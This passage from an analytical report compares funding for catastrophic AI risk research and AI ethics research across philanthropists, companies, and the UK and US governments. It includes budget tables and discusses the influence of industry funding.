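Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, selects grants by the same method but plans four rounds a year. Its first round is worth about $20 million, so the table could understate its giving. But its money comes partly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so its grants may overlap with theirs.

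Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences both fund work well beyond catastrophic AI risk. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. It also supports animal welfare, democracy and research on whether AI systems have interests of their own, so its planned $100 million may not all go to AI safety. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, made 27 academic grants for AI safety in 2025. Its wider AI programme includes research to make AI more capable, which does not count as safety funding.

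### Longview's running total

The bulletin's forecast for Longview Philanthropy is based on the total for AI risk since 2018 shown on Longview's website. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The compiler treated the $177 million increase as half a year's giving and doubled it to about $350 million, which would be nearly six times the $60 million Longview directed in 2025.

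Longview mostly advises other people on what to fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, its staff investigate projects and recommend them to wealthy donors if at least two staff members find them exceptional. The donor can then pay from a foundation or another account, or Longview can pay from one of its own funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Most of the $266 million must therefore have come from donors whose payments Longview does not list, so outsiders can't check those payments individually.

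Longview seems to have added older grants to the total. A staff member said it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount. If the 2024 amount was just under $30 million, the two years account for almost all of the $89 million, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. Some of the $60 million may have gone to nuclear weapons policy, Longview's other main subject. If not, the $89 million was probably incomplete, and part of the later increase came from adding older grants.

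The evidence for new giving is stronger. Longview went from four grantmakers in early 2025 to ten by January 2026. In June it was hiring up to three more for American AI policy, and Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* describes the organisation as "rapidly scaling our grantmaking". Even if the $89 million excluded all of 2025's giving, $117 million of the increase would remain, almost twice what Longview directed that year. Most of the increase is probably new money, unless Longview also changed how it decides which gifts to credit to its advice. But the $350 million figure assumes that donors will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first, and a single large gift in the spring would make that assumption wrong.

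Longview's total may also overlap with that of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose grant list includes nearly $16 million in general support for Longview in October 2024. Adding the two funders' totals would double-count any of that money Longview grants to other groups, but not what it spends on salaries and offices. Both organisations also count money they direct on behalf of other donors, so a gift could appear in both totals if the donor consulted both.

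### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could become one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risk, but only some of its spending belongs in that category. It works on life sciences, AI's economic effects, support for communities, and what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience team, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

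A grant to detect deception in advanced models would count as work on catastrophic risk, while a study of chatbots and teenagers' mental health would count as work on present harms. Cybersecurity work could count as either, because the same defences might stop ordinary fraud or an attack on a power grid. The bulletin's compiler counted all $250 million expected from the foundation as AI safety spending. If the foundation divided the money equally among its four resilience subjects, model safety and biosecurity would together receive $125 million. Excluding the foundation would lower the 2026 total from about $1.77 billion to $1.52 billion.

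The foundation also has a financial interest in the subject, since most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A grant that pays outsiders to find faults in AI models could reduce the value of that stake, which funds the grant. The money still belongs in a count, but the foundation's financial interest may influence which projects get it.

### Forecasts of money from AI companies

Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. She started from about $370 billion in charitable assets, which implies that donors would give away a tenth of the money each year. The Next Web reports that her figure could approach $100 billion if company valuations doubled and donors gave more quickly.

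Ransohoff's estimate covers every cause. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes global health and animal welfare groups that hope to receive some of the money. It also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who influenced many of these donors and sees a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. How much goes to catastrophic AI risk depends on the donors, most of whom have not announced their choices.

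Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate that share. The two sources of new money in his model are the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's seven co-founders. He estimated how much of their wealth they could sell, how fast they would give it away and how much would go to AI safety. In the middle scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays almost level until 2035. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast.

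The result depends heavily on assumptions about each donor. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation has $221.5 billion and gives $3.17 billion a year to AI safety, or 1.4 per cent of its assets. The Anthropic founders have $78.3 billion but give $3.68 billion, or 4.7 per cent. If the founders gave AI safety half as much as Chuzeville assumes, the yearly total would fall to about $5 billion.

Chuzeville also estimated how much the field could use well. Organisations have to find staff and managers before they can spend more, so in his model they use only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion in 2028. About $20 billion builds up unspent by 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033.

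His estimate of $220 million in total funding for 2025 looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. His stricter definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference. But if Coefficient Giving's figure is used as the starting point, funding would increase about nineteenfold by 2028, not thirty-one-fold as he reports. The field may also be able to grow faster than he assumed, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 than he thought all AI safety groups could use in 2028. However, those commitments cover several years, and nobody yet knows how well the recipients will spend the money.

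### Anthropic's share sale

Some of the wealth in these forecasts became easier to value in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders had already pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued that pledge in October using the latest private share price. At the public offering price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, about 40 per cent more, entirely because the share price had risen.

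The pledge is not binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' promises as revocable statements of intent, with no decision on amounts, dates or recipients. The founders may also have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares, so Chuzeville's assumption that large gifts would begin in 2028 is still plausible.

TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's other charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion. They consist of a company fund that holds 5 per cent of the shares, shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matching gifts. All three rise and fall with the share price. Canelakes calculated that the estimate had dropped to $144 billion by the following Monday. That $12 billion drop was nearly seven times the whole field's expected funding for 2026. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk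 of their shares until spring 2027. Many may then put the money into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

Anthropic's giving so far has mostly gone to causes other than catastrophic risk. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million to placing early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The labour-market research is closer to the agenda that Humanity AI funds than to work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's closest contribution to catastrophic risk work is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes that as policy spending, not charity, and the safeguards could also concern present harms.

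Dependence on AI shares creates a risk similar to that exposed by FTX's collapse, although Anthropic has a large business and investors can see its accounts. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI valuations would cut the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies. Organisations that had hired staff because they expected the money would then have to find other funding or shrink.

Some of the growth in spending in 2026 is preparation for gifts that donors have not yet made. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready for new donors, though it admits that it does not know how much money will arrive or when.

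## Who pays for research on AI ethics and fairness

McAleese could estimate spending on catastrophic risk because a few funders make most of the grants, label them as AI safety and publish them. Research on AI ethics has no comparable group of funders. Universities pay for it through salaries, government research councils through general grants, foundations through civil-rights and journalism programmes, and technology companies through faculty awards and their own staff. Few of these payments are labelled as AI ethics. Several researchers have traced company money in the field, but their studies don't estimate total annual spending by all funders, and adding up their results would not give a reliable figure.

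### Funding without a label

A search of grant databases for "AI ethics" could easily miss money that pays for this research. It would probably find little of the funding behind *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), a paper entirely about AI ethics that critiques the field's leading conference. The three researchers disclosed who paid their salaries. Young's came from a US National Science Foundation grant on "contextual integrity", a theory of privacy. Katell's came partly from British research-council grants and partly from public money for the Alan Turing Institute. A grant about art and national heritage covered a sixth of Krafft's salary, and the rest came from a university fund that consists mainly of student fees.

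*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) extracted funders from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 51 per cent of papers named a public or nonprofit funder, 10 per cent named a company and 39 per cent named no funder. The papers that named no funder still cost money, often for salaries paid from a university's general budget.

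Those ten conferences cover AI in general, so the shares may differ for ethics research. But if they are at all similar, a total that counts only company and foundation money would miss most of the field.

### Professors with company money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known attempt to trace company money to ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. They counted 49 of the professors as working on AI ethics because each had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

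There was too little published information to determine who had funded 16 of the 49. Of the other 33, 19 (58 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. The number rises to 32 (97 per cent) if it includes those who had received company money for graduate or postdoctoral work, or had ever held a job, internship or consultancy with one of the companies. The share of all 49 with direct grants would be 39 per cent if none of the 16 unknown cases had ever received one, and 71 per cent if all of them had.

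These figures don't show that companies single out ethics researchers. Among professors who worked on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58 per cent) had received company grants. The share among all computer science professors in the sample was 52 per cent.

Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties from any point in a career and did not add up the amounts, so a small award from decades ago counts the same as a large current grant. Their sample also excludes law, sociology and philosophy departments, and they warned against generalising from four elite universities. It is also unclear how much ethics research the 49 professors did. They would amount to about five full-time researchers if each spent a tenth of their working time on it, or 49 if they did nothing else. McAleese had the same difficulty working out how much safety research academics do.

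Later papers have overstated these results. Young and colleagues cite them as evidence that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments have received funding from large technology companies. That description fits the 97 per cent figure, which includes past jobs, better than the 58 per cent figure for grants, and one of the departments, Toronto, is in Canada. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 59 per cent of papers on ethics and social effects in top AI journals have an author with financial ties to such companies. That figure appears to come from Abdalla and Abdalla's separate check of 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had such an author.

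### Company funding at FAccT

Young, Katell and Krafft criticised the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They closely examined one 2021 paper, an audit of hiring software made by Pymetrics, but did not calculate what share of the conference's papers had company funding. Pymetrics set the audit's criteria, paid the university team that carried it out, and employed four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive.

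The auditors found that the software met an American guideline on discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics has since advertised the product as "independently audited".

The published paper disclosed the arrangement, and the auditors gained access to source code that outsiders can't normally inspect. Young and colleagues object that the company's criteria kept the study narrow. For example, the auditors did not examine how such software changes the balance of power between employers and applicants. The case shows how a sponsor can limit a study's question without altering its results, though one paper can't show how often this happens.

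The conference's own finances are easier to measure. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, itemised its income of $775,000 for 2022.

| Source of FAccT's 2022 income | Amount | Share of income (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Company sponsors | $260,000 | 34% |
| One-time grant from ACM, the conference's parent society | $223,000 | 29% |
| Registration fees | $187,000 | 24% |
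| Foundation sponsors | $105,000 | 14% |

Companies supplied 71 per cent of the sponsorship but only about a third of total income. Their true share of income is probably somewhat higher, because some people who paid registration fees worked for technology firms and presumably charged the fees to their employers.

### From one budget to a total

To estimate spending for the whole field, someone would have to compile similar accounts for every conference, institute and laboratory, then remove any money counted twice. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's $10,000 for FAccT would appear in both the foundation's grant records and the conference's accounts. A professor's registration fee might come from a government grant already in the estimate.

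A research institute's annual income and its sources are hard to establish from public records. The grants to AI Now from Humanity AI's pooled fund and the MacArthur Foundation total $2.5 million, but that can't be treated as one year's income because the grants may last several years and AI Now may have other funders. An American charity's annual tax return gives its total income but usually doesn't show donors' names. If an institute has a fiscal sponsor, as Humanity AI does, the return may combine its money with that of unrelated projects.

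A careful estimate for an institute such as AI Now or DAIR would start with its total income for the year, from a tax return or audited accounts. The estimator would then match as much of that income as possible to published foundation grants, spread multi-year grants over the years they cover, and report the source of the remainder as unknown. This would produce a usable figure for an institute that works only on present harms.

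For organisations that do more than ethics research, even complete information about the funders would not show how much of their money pays for ethics work. Abdalla and Abdalla report that about a third of the funding for Toronto's Vector Institute came from industry, with governments supplying most of the rest. But Vector does many kinds of AI research, so anyone estimating ethics funding would still have to decide how much of its budget went to ethics.

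Young and colleagues proposed a registry in which laboratories, departments and universities would report their funding over time, so that individual researchers would not have to trace money their universities pool. No one could calculate a total from the registry unless it recorded amounts and used an agreed definition of ethics research.

### What researchers disclose

The share of papers with company support depends heavily on how it is counted. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, sorted authors' affiliations in 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 28 per cent had at least one company-affiliated author. The share stayed above a quarter from 2018 onwards and peaked at 36 per cent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas examined language-processing papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that only 11 per cent acknowledged company funding.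 Much of the gap probably arises because companies pay for research through their employees' salaries, even when the paper doesn't list the employer as a funder.

The choice of papers also affects the percentage. According to Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues found company ties, counting both affiliations and funding, in nearly 80 per cent of the top-cited machine-learning papers they examined for 2018–19. None of these three percentages is specific to ethics.

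Disclosure rules differ between conferences. FAccT did not require full funding disclosures during peer review in 2021 but introduced more detailed disclosures in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg noted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, still did not require authors to make a conflict-of-interest statement.

A recent audit of research on social media, a neighbouring field, suggests that such disclosure rules may reveal little anyway. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for grants, jobs and joint research linking the papers' authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Forty-nine per cent of the papers had an author with a tie that fell within the journals' disclosure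 periods, but only 20 per cent disclosed a company connection anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such ties.

Their definition is broad. A joint paper with a Microsoft employee counts as a tie even if the new study concerns Facebook, so some of these authors may have had no reason to think they were hiding anything.

The researchers also compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The group of editors was small, and the margin of error ran from 5 to 25 per cent. This does not mean that other counts are too low by a factor of seven, since many of the missing years may belong to people those counts already include. But if company funding is equally hard to see in AI ethics, a count based only on acknowledgements would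 be much too low.

### The capture objection

Critics of company funding worry more about its effect on which harms researchers choose to study, which they call influence capture, than about false results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen without dishonesty. A company chooses from a varied group of scientists, funds those whose interests already suit it and does not interfere with their work. The funded scientists publish more and win promotion, and their approach gradually becomes the usual one. As an example of work that suits companies, the paper cites research on labels that discourage users from sharing false posts, which draws attention away from the platform's design.

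Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company influence in AI ethics encourages people to treat fairness as a mathematical problem with a technical solution. Fairness and privacy papers predominate in Silva's data, which is consistent with this argument. But the same pattern could have arisen without company money, because a fairness measure is easier to test and to publish at a computer science conference than a study of working conditions.

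The social media audit is a more direct test. Papers about the sharing of misinformation had company ties more often than the collection's average, and papers about how platforms work had them less often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues admit they can't prove funding caused the difference. Scientists who study how users share false news may simply need more data from the companies.

Companies may also influence the field through what their own researchers leave out. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), an analysis of more than six million articles, found that industry had a large presence in conventional AI research but a fairly modest one in research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' most cited research on safety and reliability concentrated on aligning and testing models before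 release. Harms that appear only after people start using a system get less attention in such work.

Defenders of company funding reply that disclosure and a mix of funders limit the danger. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors pay into a general fund, can't specify how the conference spends their money, and have no say over papers or speakers. The steering committee can also reject sponsors, and it rejected Google and Meta in 2022. But the conference accepted $75,000 that year from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google.

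The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, has a similar rule. An employee explains in *Regulating Reality* (2025) that it combines foundation grants with company contributions, and that its main corporate funding is general support with no conditions on its use. Such rules stop a company from paying for a particular study, but they don't determine who has influence inside the organisation. Abdalla and Abdalla note that the human rights group Access Now left the Partnership because it saw no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

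Dependence on sponsors is harder to remove than direct control by them. FAccT's registration fees in 2022 fell about $150,000 short of the cost of the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's fee. (Barocas and Hildebrandt put the gap at nearly $200,000, but their total is $50,000 more than the sum of the items they list.) Organisers who need a sponsor to cover that gap may hesitate to offend it, even if the sponsor never asks for anything. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended that fees cover the essential costs and that no sponsor provide more than 20 per cent of the sponsorship. Four sponsors had each provided 20.5 per cent in 2022, so the cap would have changed little.

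People in the field disagree about what role industry should have in the FAccT conference. In a survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one participant wanted stricter funding disclosure and fewer company researchers among the organisers, while others hoped the conference would find a way for industry to contribute.

The field might still depend on technology money if foundations replaced companies as its funders. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that many foundations rely on technology fortunes and invest in the same companies that critics want to avoid. The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up Luminate, which provided $75,000 of FAccT's $105,000 in foundation money. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that a conference that can attract company sponsors should perhaps leave foundation grants to civil society groups, which have fewer alternatives.

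Work on catastrophic risk has a similar problem because it depends on Coefficient Giving. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an institution to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI, recommends philanthropic funding because it can be independent of AI companies. It also warns that major donors can change their priorities quickly, and that their assumptions about AI risk could influence what the institution monitors. A philanthropist who funds only like-minded researchers can narrow a field much as a company can. Safety researchers may also have fewer alternatives if the money stops, since a nonprofit that loses its main donor may have to close, while an ethics professor who loses a Google award can still apply to a research council and keep her university salary.

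## Research budgets in the United Kingdom

The British government funds work on both present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk, and until July 2026 did so mainly through one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of the government's identifiable money for catastrophic AI risk goes to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Research on present harms depends more on UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder and the parent body of its research councils. UKRI has a far larger AI budget than the institute, but only a small part of it is easy to identify as "responsible AI", the British label for much of the work on fairness, trust and social effects.

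### The AI Security Institute's budget

The AI Security Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government gave the taskforce £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The £100 million was start-up money, not a yearly budget, so the smaller figures published since don't necessarily mean a cut.

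Under the spending plan that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025, the institute was to get £66 million in the financial year 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which adds up to £240 million over those four later years. UKRI's budget for 2026/27 in the same table is about 150 times the institute's.

The plan's only footnote on the institute says the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". It doesn't list those operations or explain why maintaining them will cost £6 million a year less, a cut of 9 per cent before inflation. The £66 million may have included one-off costs, or the institute may have to economise. DSIT also warned that the whole table was only a guide, because the department might move money between years and programmes. In June 2026, after the first of the £60 million years had begun, the AI Security Institute's website still gave its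 funding as £66 million a year.

The budget probably understates the resources available to the institute. Besides more than 100 technical staff, it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It shares these facilities with other researchers and doesn't say how much of the computing time it uses. A 2 per cent share would be equivalent to £30 million of equipment, or half of a year's planned budget.

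The plan also went out of date within a year. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget later that month included it. The Treasury did not specify in its announcement what period the money would cover. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the institute receives all of it before April 2030, the four-year total becomes £360 million.

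### The new name and the old budget

The institute at first dealt mainly with dangers such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and a loss of control over AI. Meyer (2025) notes in Fortune that it also had "a partial focus" on societal risks, including misinformation and bias. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

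The government kept some present harms in the institute's remit. The institute was to continue studying how criminals use AI to commit fraud and to make images of child sexual abuse, and it gained a new team for such crimes, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute's research areas in 2026 also included human influence, meaning the use of AI to change people's views, and societal resilience, meaning how society can cope as AI spreads through important sectors.

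Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In his statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said the new name better described priorities the staff had always had. Some outside experts disagreed and were worried, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The Independent quotes him in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Both accounts could be true if the institute spent very little on bias before 2025. The announcement would then have changed few people's jobs but made work on bias less likely to grow.

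Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He gave no budget for either, so the letter doesn't show whether the department spent more or less on bias after the change. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", which kept loss of control within the institute's remit.

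The episode makes the institute's budget hard to classify. Suppose a researcher sorts spending by each body's stated remit. In January 2025 the researcher assigns a fifth of a £66 million budget to present harms because the remit includes bias and misinformation. In March the researcher reads the new remit and assigns the whole budget to catastrophic risk. Recorded spending on present harms has fallen by about £13 million, even if all staff are doing the same work as before. A second researcher who treats fraud and child abuse images as present harms might record no fall, or even a rise. Spending figures for each project would resolve the difference, but DSIT's plan has only one line for the whole institute.

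### Grants for alignment and security

The institute's largest known grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the project had over £27 million and had made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant would be about £450,000 if those projects received all the money, but it is unclear whether the £27 million must also fund a second round, which was due to open in the summer. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the subjects include computer science, economics, cryptography and cognitive science.

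Only part of this is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI says it has no influence on which projects the institute selects, but the worry about influence capture in AI ethics applies here too. A company might be much more willing to pay for research on better ways to control its models than for research on whether it should build them.

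The list of partners also makes double counting likely. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both contribute to the Alignment Project and appear in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and risky research, are also partners. Adding the £27 million to the philanthropic totals and to the budgets of the institute, UKRI and ARIA could count some of it twice. The institute also does not say whether the money it contributes to grants comes out of its £66 million.

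The institute's Challenge Fund is smaller, at £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Each project can receive up to £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25 projects. It supports research on preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure and keeping AI under human oversight. A project on oversight would usually count as work on catastrophic risk, but one on misuse could be about pathogens or about bank fraud. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* says researchers anywhere in the world can apply, so some of this British money can go to work done abroad.

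The institute has also made systemic safety grants, which fund research on protecting the people and institutions that use AI rather than on improving the models. These are the hardest of its grants to classify, because a study of how hospitals or banks cope with faulty AI is useful whether the fault leads to a biased decision or a catastrophe. The institute's website gives a single total of more than £15 million for its grant funding and doesn't show how much of that is for systemic safety.

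ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme takes a more mathematical approach. It aims to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. Researchers describe mathematically where an AI system will work and what it must not do there. The system must then supply evidence that a proposed action stays within those limits, and a separate program checks the evidence before the action goes ahead. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and in how such methods would fit into society.

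The programme counts mainly as catastrophic-risk research, since it is meant for AI too capable for ordinary testing. But a proof that an AI system can't overload a power grid would also be useful with today's AI. DSIT's plan gives no separate figure for the programme, only ARIA's total budget, which rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. Most of that budget is unrelated to AI safety, so counting all of it would make British spending on AI safety look several times larger than it is.

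### Responsible AI at UKRI

UKRI's best-documented programme on present AI harms is Responsible AI UK, a group of universities led by Southampton. It received £31 million from a package of more than £50 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023). If spread over five years, that is £6.2 million a year, about a tenth of the AI Security Institute's planned budget.

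Responsible AI UK's *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes work on bias in systems, in data and in public debate about AI. The programme's stated purpose, to make AI more responsible and trustworthy, is much broader and would also cover a project on whether doctors can rely on an AI diagnosis. Counting the whole £31 million as spending on present harms is reasonable for a rough comparison but probably overstates that spending slightly.

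UKRI also funds Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme run through its Arts and Humanities Research Council. BRAID places research fellows in government departments and regulators such as Ofcom, where they work on AI regulation, intellectual property and public trust in AI-generated information. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* mentions the fellows but doesn't give their cost. The British Academy, which also receives public money, pays part of that cost.

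Doctoral training centres are even harder to classify. A centre with "responsible" in its name may have one student who studies discrimination in hiring and another who is trying to make a language model more accurate. Counting all of the centre's funding would overstate its work on present harms, while leaving it out would miss researchers at the start of their careers. A more accurate estimate would require reading the students' thesis topics.

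These programmes are small compared with UKRI's plans for AI as a whole. In February 2026, UKRI announced £1.6 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030, an average of £400 million a year. Its AI strategy has six priorities, one of which is "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI". The government's announcement doesn't break down the funding by priority, and the two sums it specifies are for other purposes: up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge.

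UKRI would need to spend 15 per cent of the £1.6 billion on responsible AI to match the institute's original £240 million over the same four years, and 22.5 per cent to match £360 million. An equal split among the six priorities would give each about 17 per cent, but nothing suggests that UKRI plans to divide the money equally, and computing facilities cost much more than employing ethicists.

The £1.6 billion is an uncertain denominator. It includes work that UKRI does on the government's behalf, and the plans for that work may change. It excludes AI research funded from the rest of UKRI's budget, so it may not count an ordinary research-council grant to a philosopher studying surveillance. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that AI spending would rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. A steady rise to that level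 would total less than £1.6 billion over four years, so either most of the increase comes at once or the two figures cover different programmes. The trend is also hard to measure, because UKRI says its new allocations can't be compared directly with earlier budgets.

### The two columns

The table brings these lines together with three others from the 2026 Budget.

| Funding line | Published sum | Yearly figure | Possible classification |
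|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 plan | £66m in 2025/26, then £240m over four years | £66m, then £60m | Mainly catastrophic risk; fraud, child abuse images and societal resilience could count as present harms |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 addition | £120m | No period given | As above |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m, partly from companies and foundations | No period given | Mainly catastrophic risk |
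| Challenge Fund | £5m | No period given | Either |
| ARIA, including Safeguarded AI | £184m in 2025/26, then £1.22bn over four years | £184m, rising to £400m | Safeguarded AI mainly catastrophic risk; most of the rest neither |
| Responsible AI UK | £31m, announced in 2023 | £6.2m if spent over five years | Mainly present harms |
| UKRI funding for AI | £1.6bn, 2026–2030 | £400m on average | Mostly neither; responsible AI mainly present harms |
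| AI Economics Institute | £23m in new money over three years | £7.7m | Present harms or neither |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | No period given | Catastrophic risk or general health protection |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | No period given | Either |

The AI Economics Institute studies AI's effects on jobs and living standards, which the foundations behind Humanity AI would count as part of their agenda, but it also studies productivity and growth. The biosecurity initiative is as hard to classify as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. The National Agentic Security Unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Such an incident is a present harm once it has happened, but many people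 would study it mainly to learn about a larger loss of control.

Classifying the institute's money differently can reverse the comparison. Counting its planned £60 million a year as catastrophic-risk spending, and only Responsible AI UK and the AI Economics Institute as spending on present harms, gives a ratio of about four to one. Moving £23 million of the institute's budget to present harms would make the two equal, but its work on fraud, child abuse images and societal resilience probably accounts for well under that amount. UKRI could close the gap without any reclassification by spending about £46 million a year on responsible AI beyond the Southampton programme, which is less than 12 per cent of its average yearly funding for AI.

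In July 2026, the UK government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it was breaking up DSIT and moving the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Later budgets may therefore be harder to compare, because the AI Security Institute and UKRI may no longer appear in the same spending table.

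## Research budgets in the United States and other countries

Of the several American agencies that fund work on present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk, the two most relevant here are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI systems and is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. NSF funds university research on AI, including its fairness and safety. CAISI received about $10 million in the 2026 financial year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. CAISI also does a good deal of work unrelated to catastrophic risk, and other agencies study that risk too, so its budget is a poor measure of American spending on the subject, though people often cite it to show how little the country spends.

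### CAISI's $10 million

CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in 2026, including up to $10 million through CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years.

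NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly different figures, putting the agency's AI budget for 2026 at $56 million and CAISI's existing funding at $11 million. The $56 million is consistent with a minimum of $55 million, but the $11 million is above the $10 million ceiling, so NIST may be including costs that it pays from the rest of its AI money.

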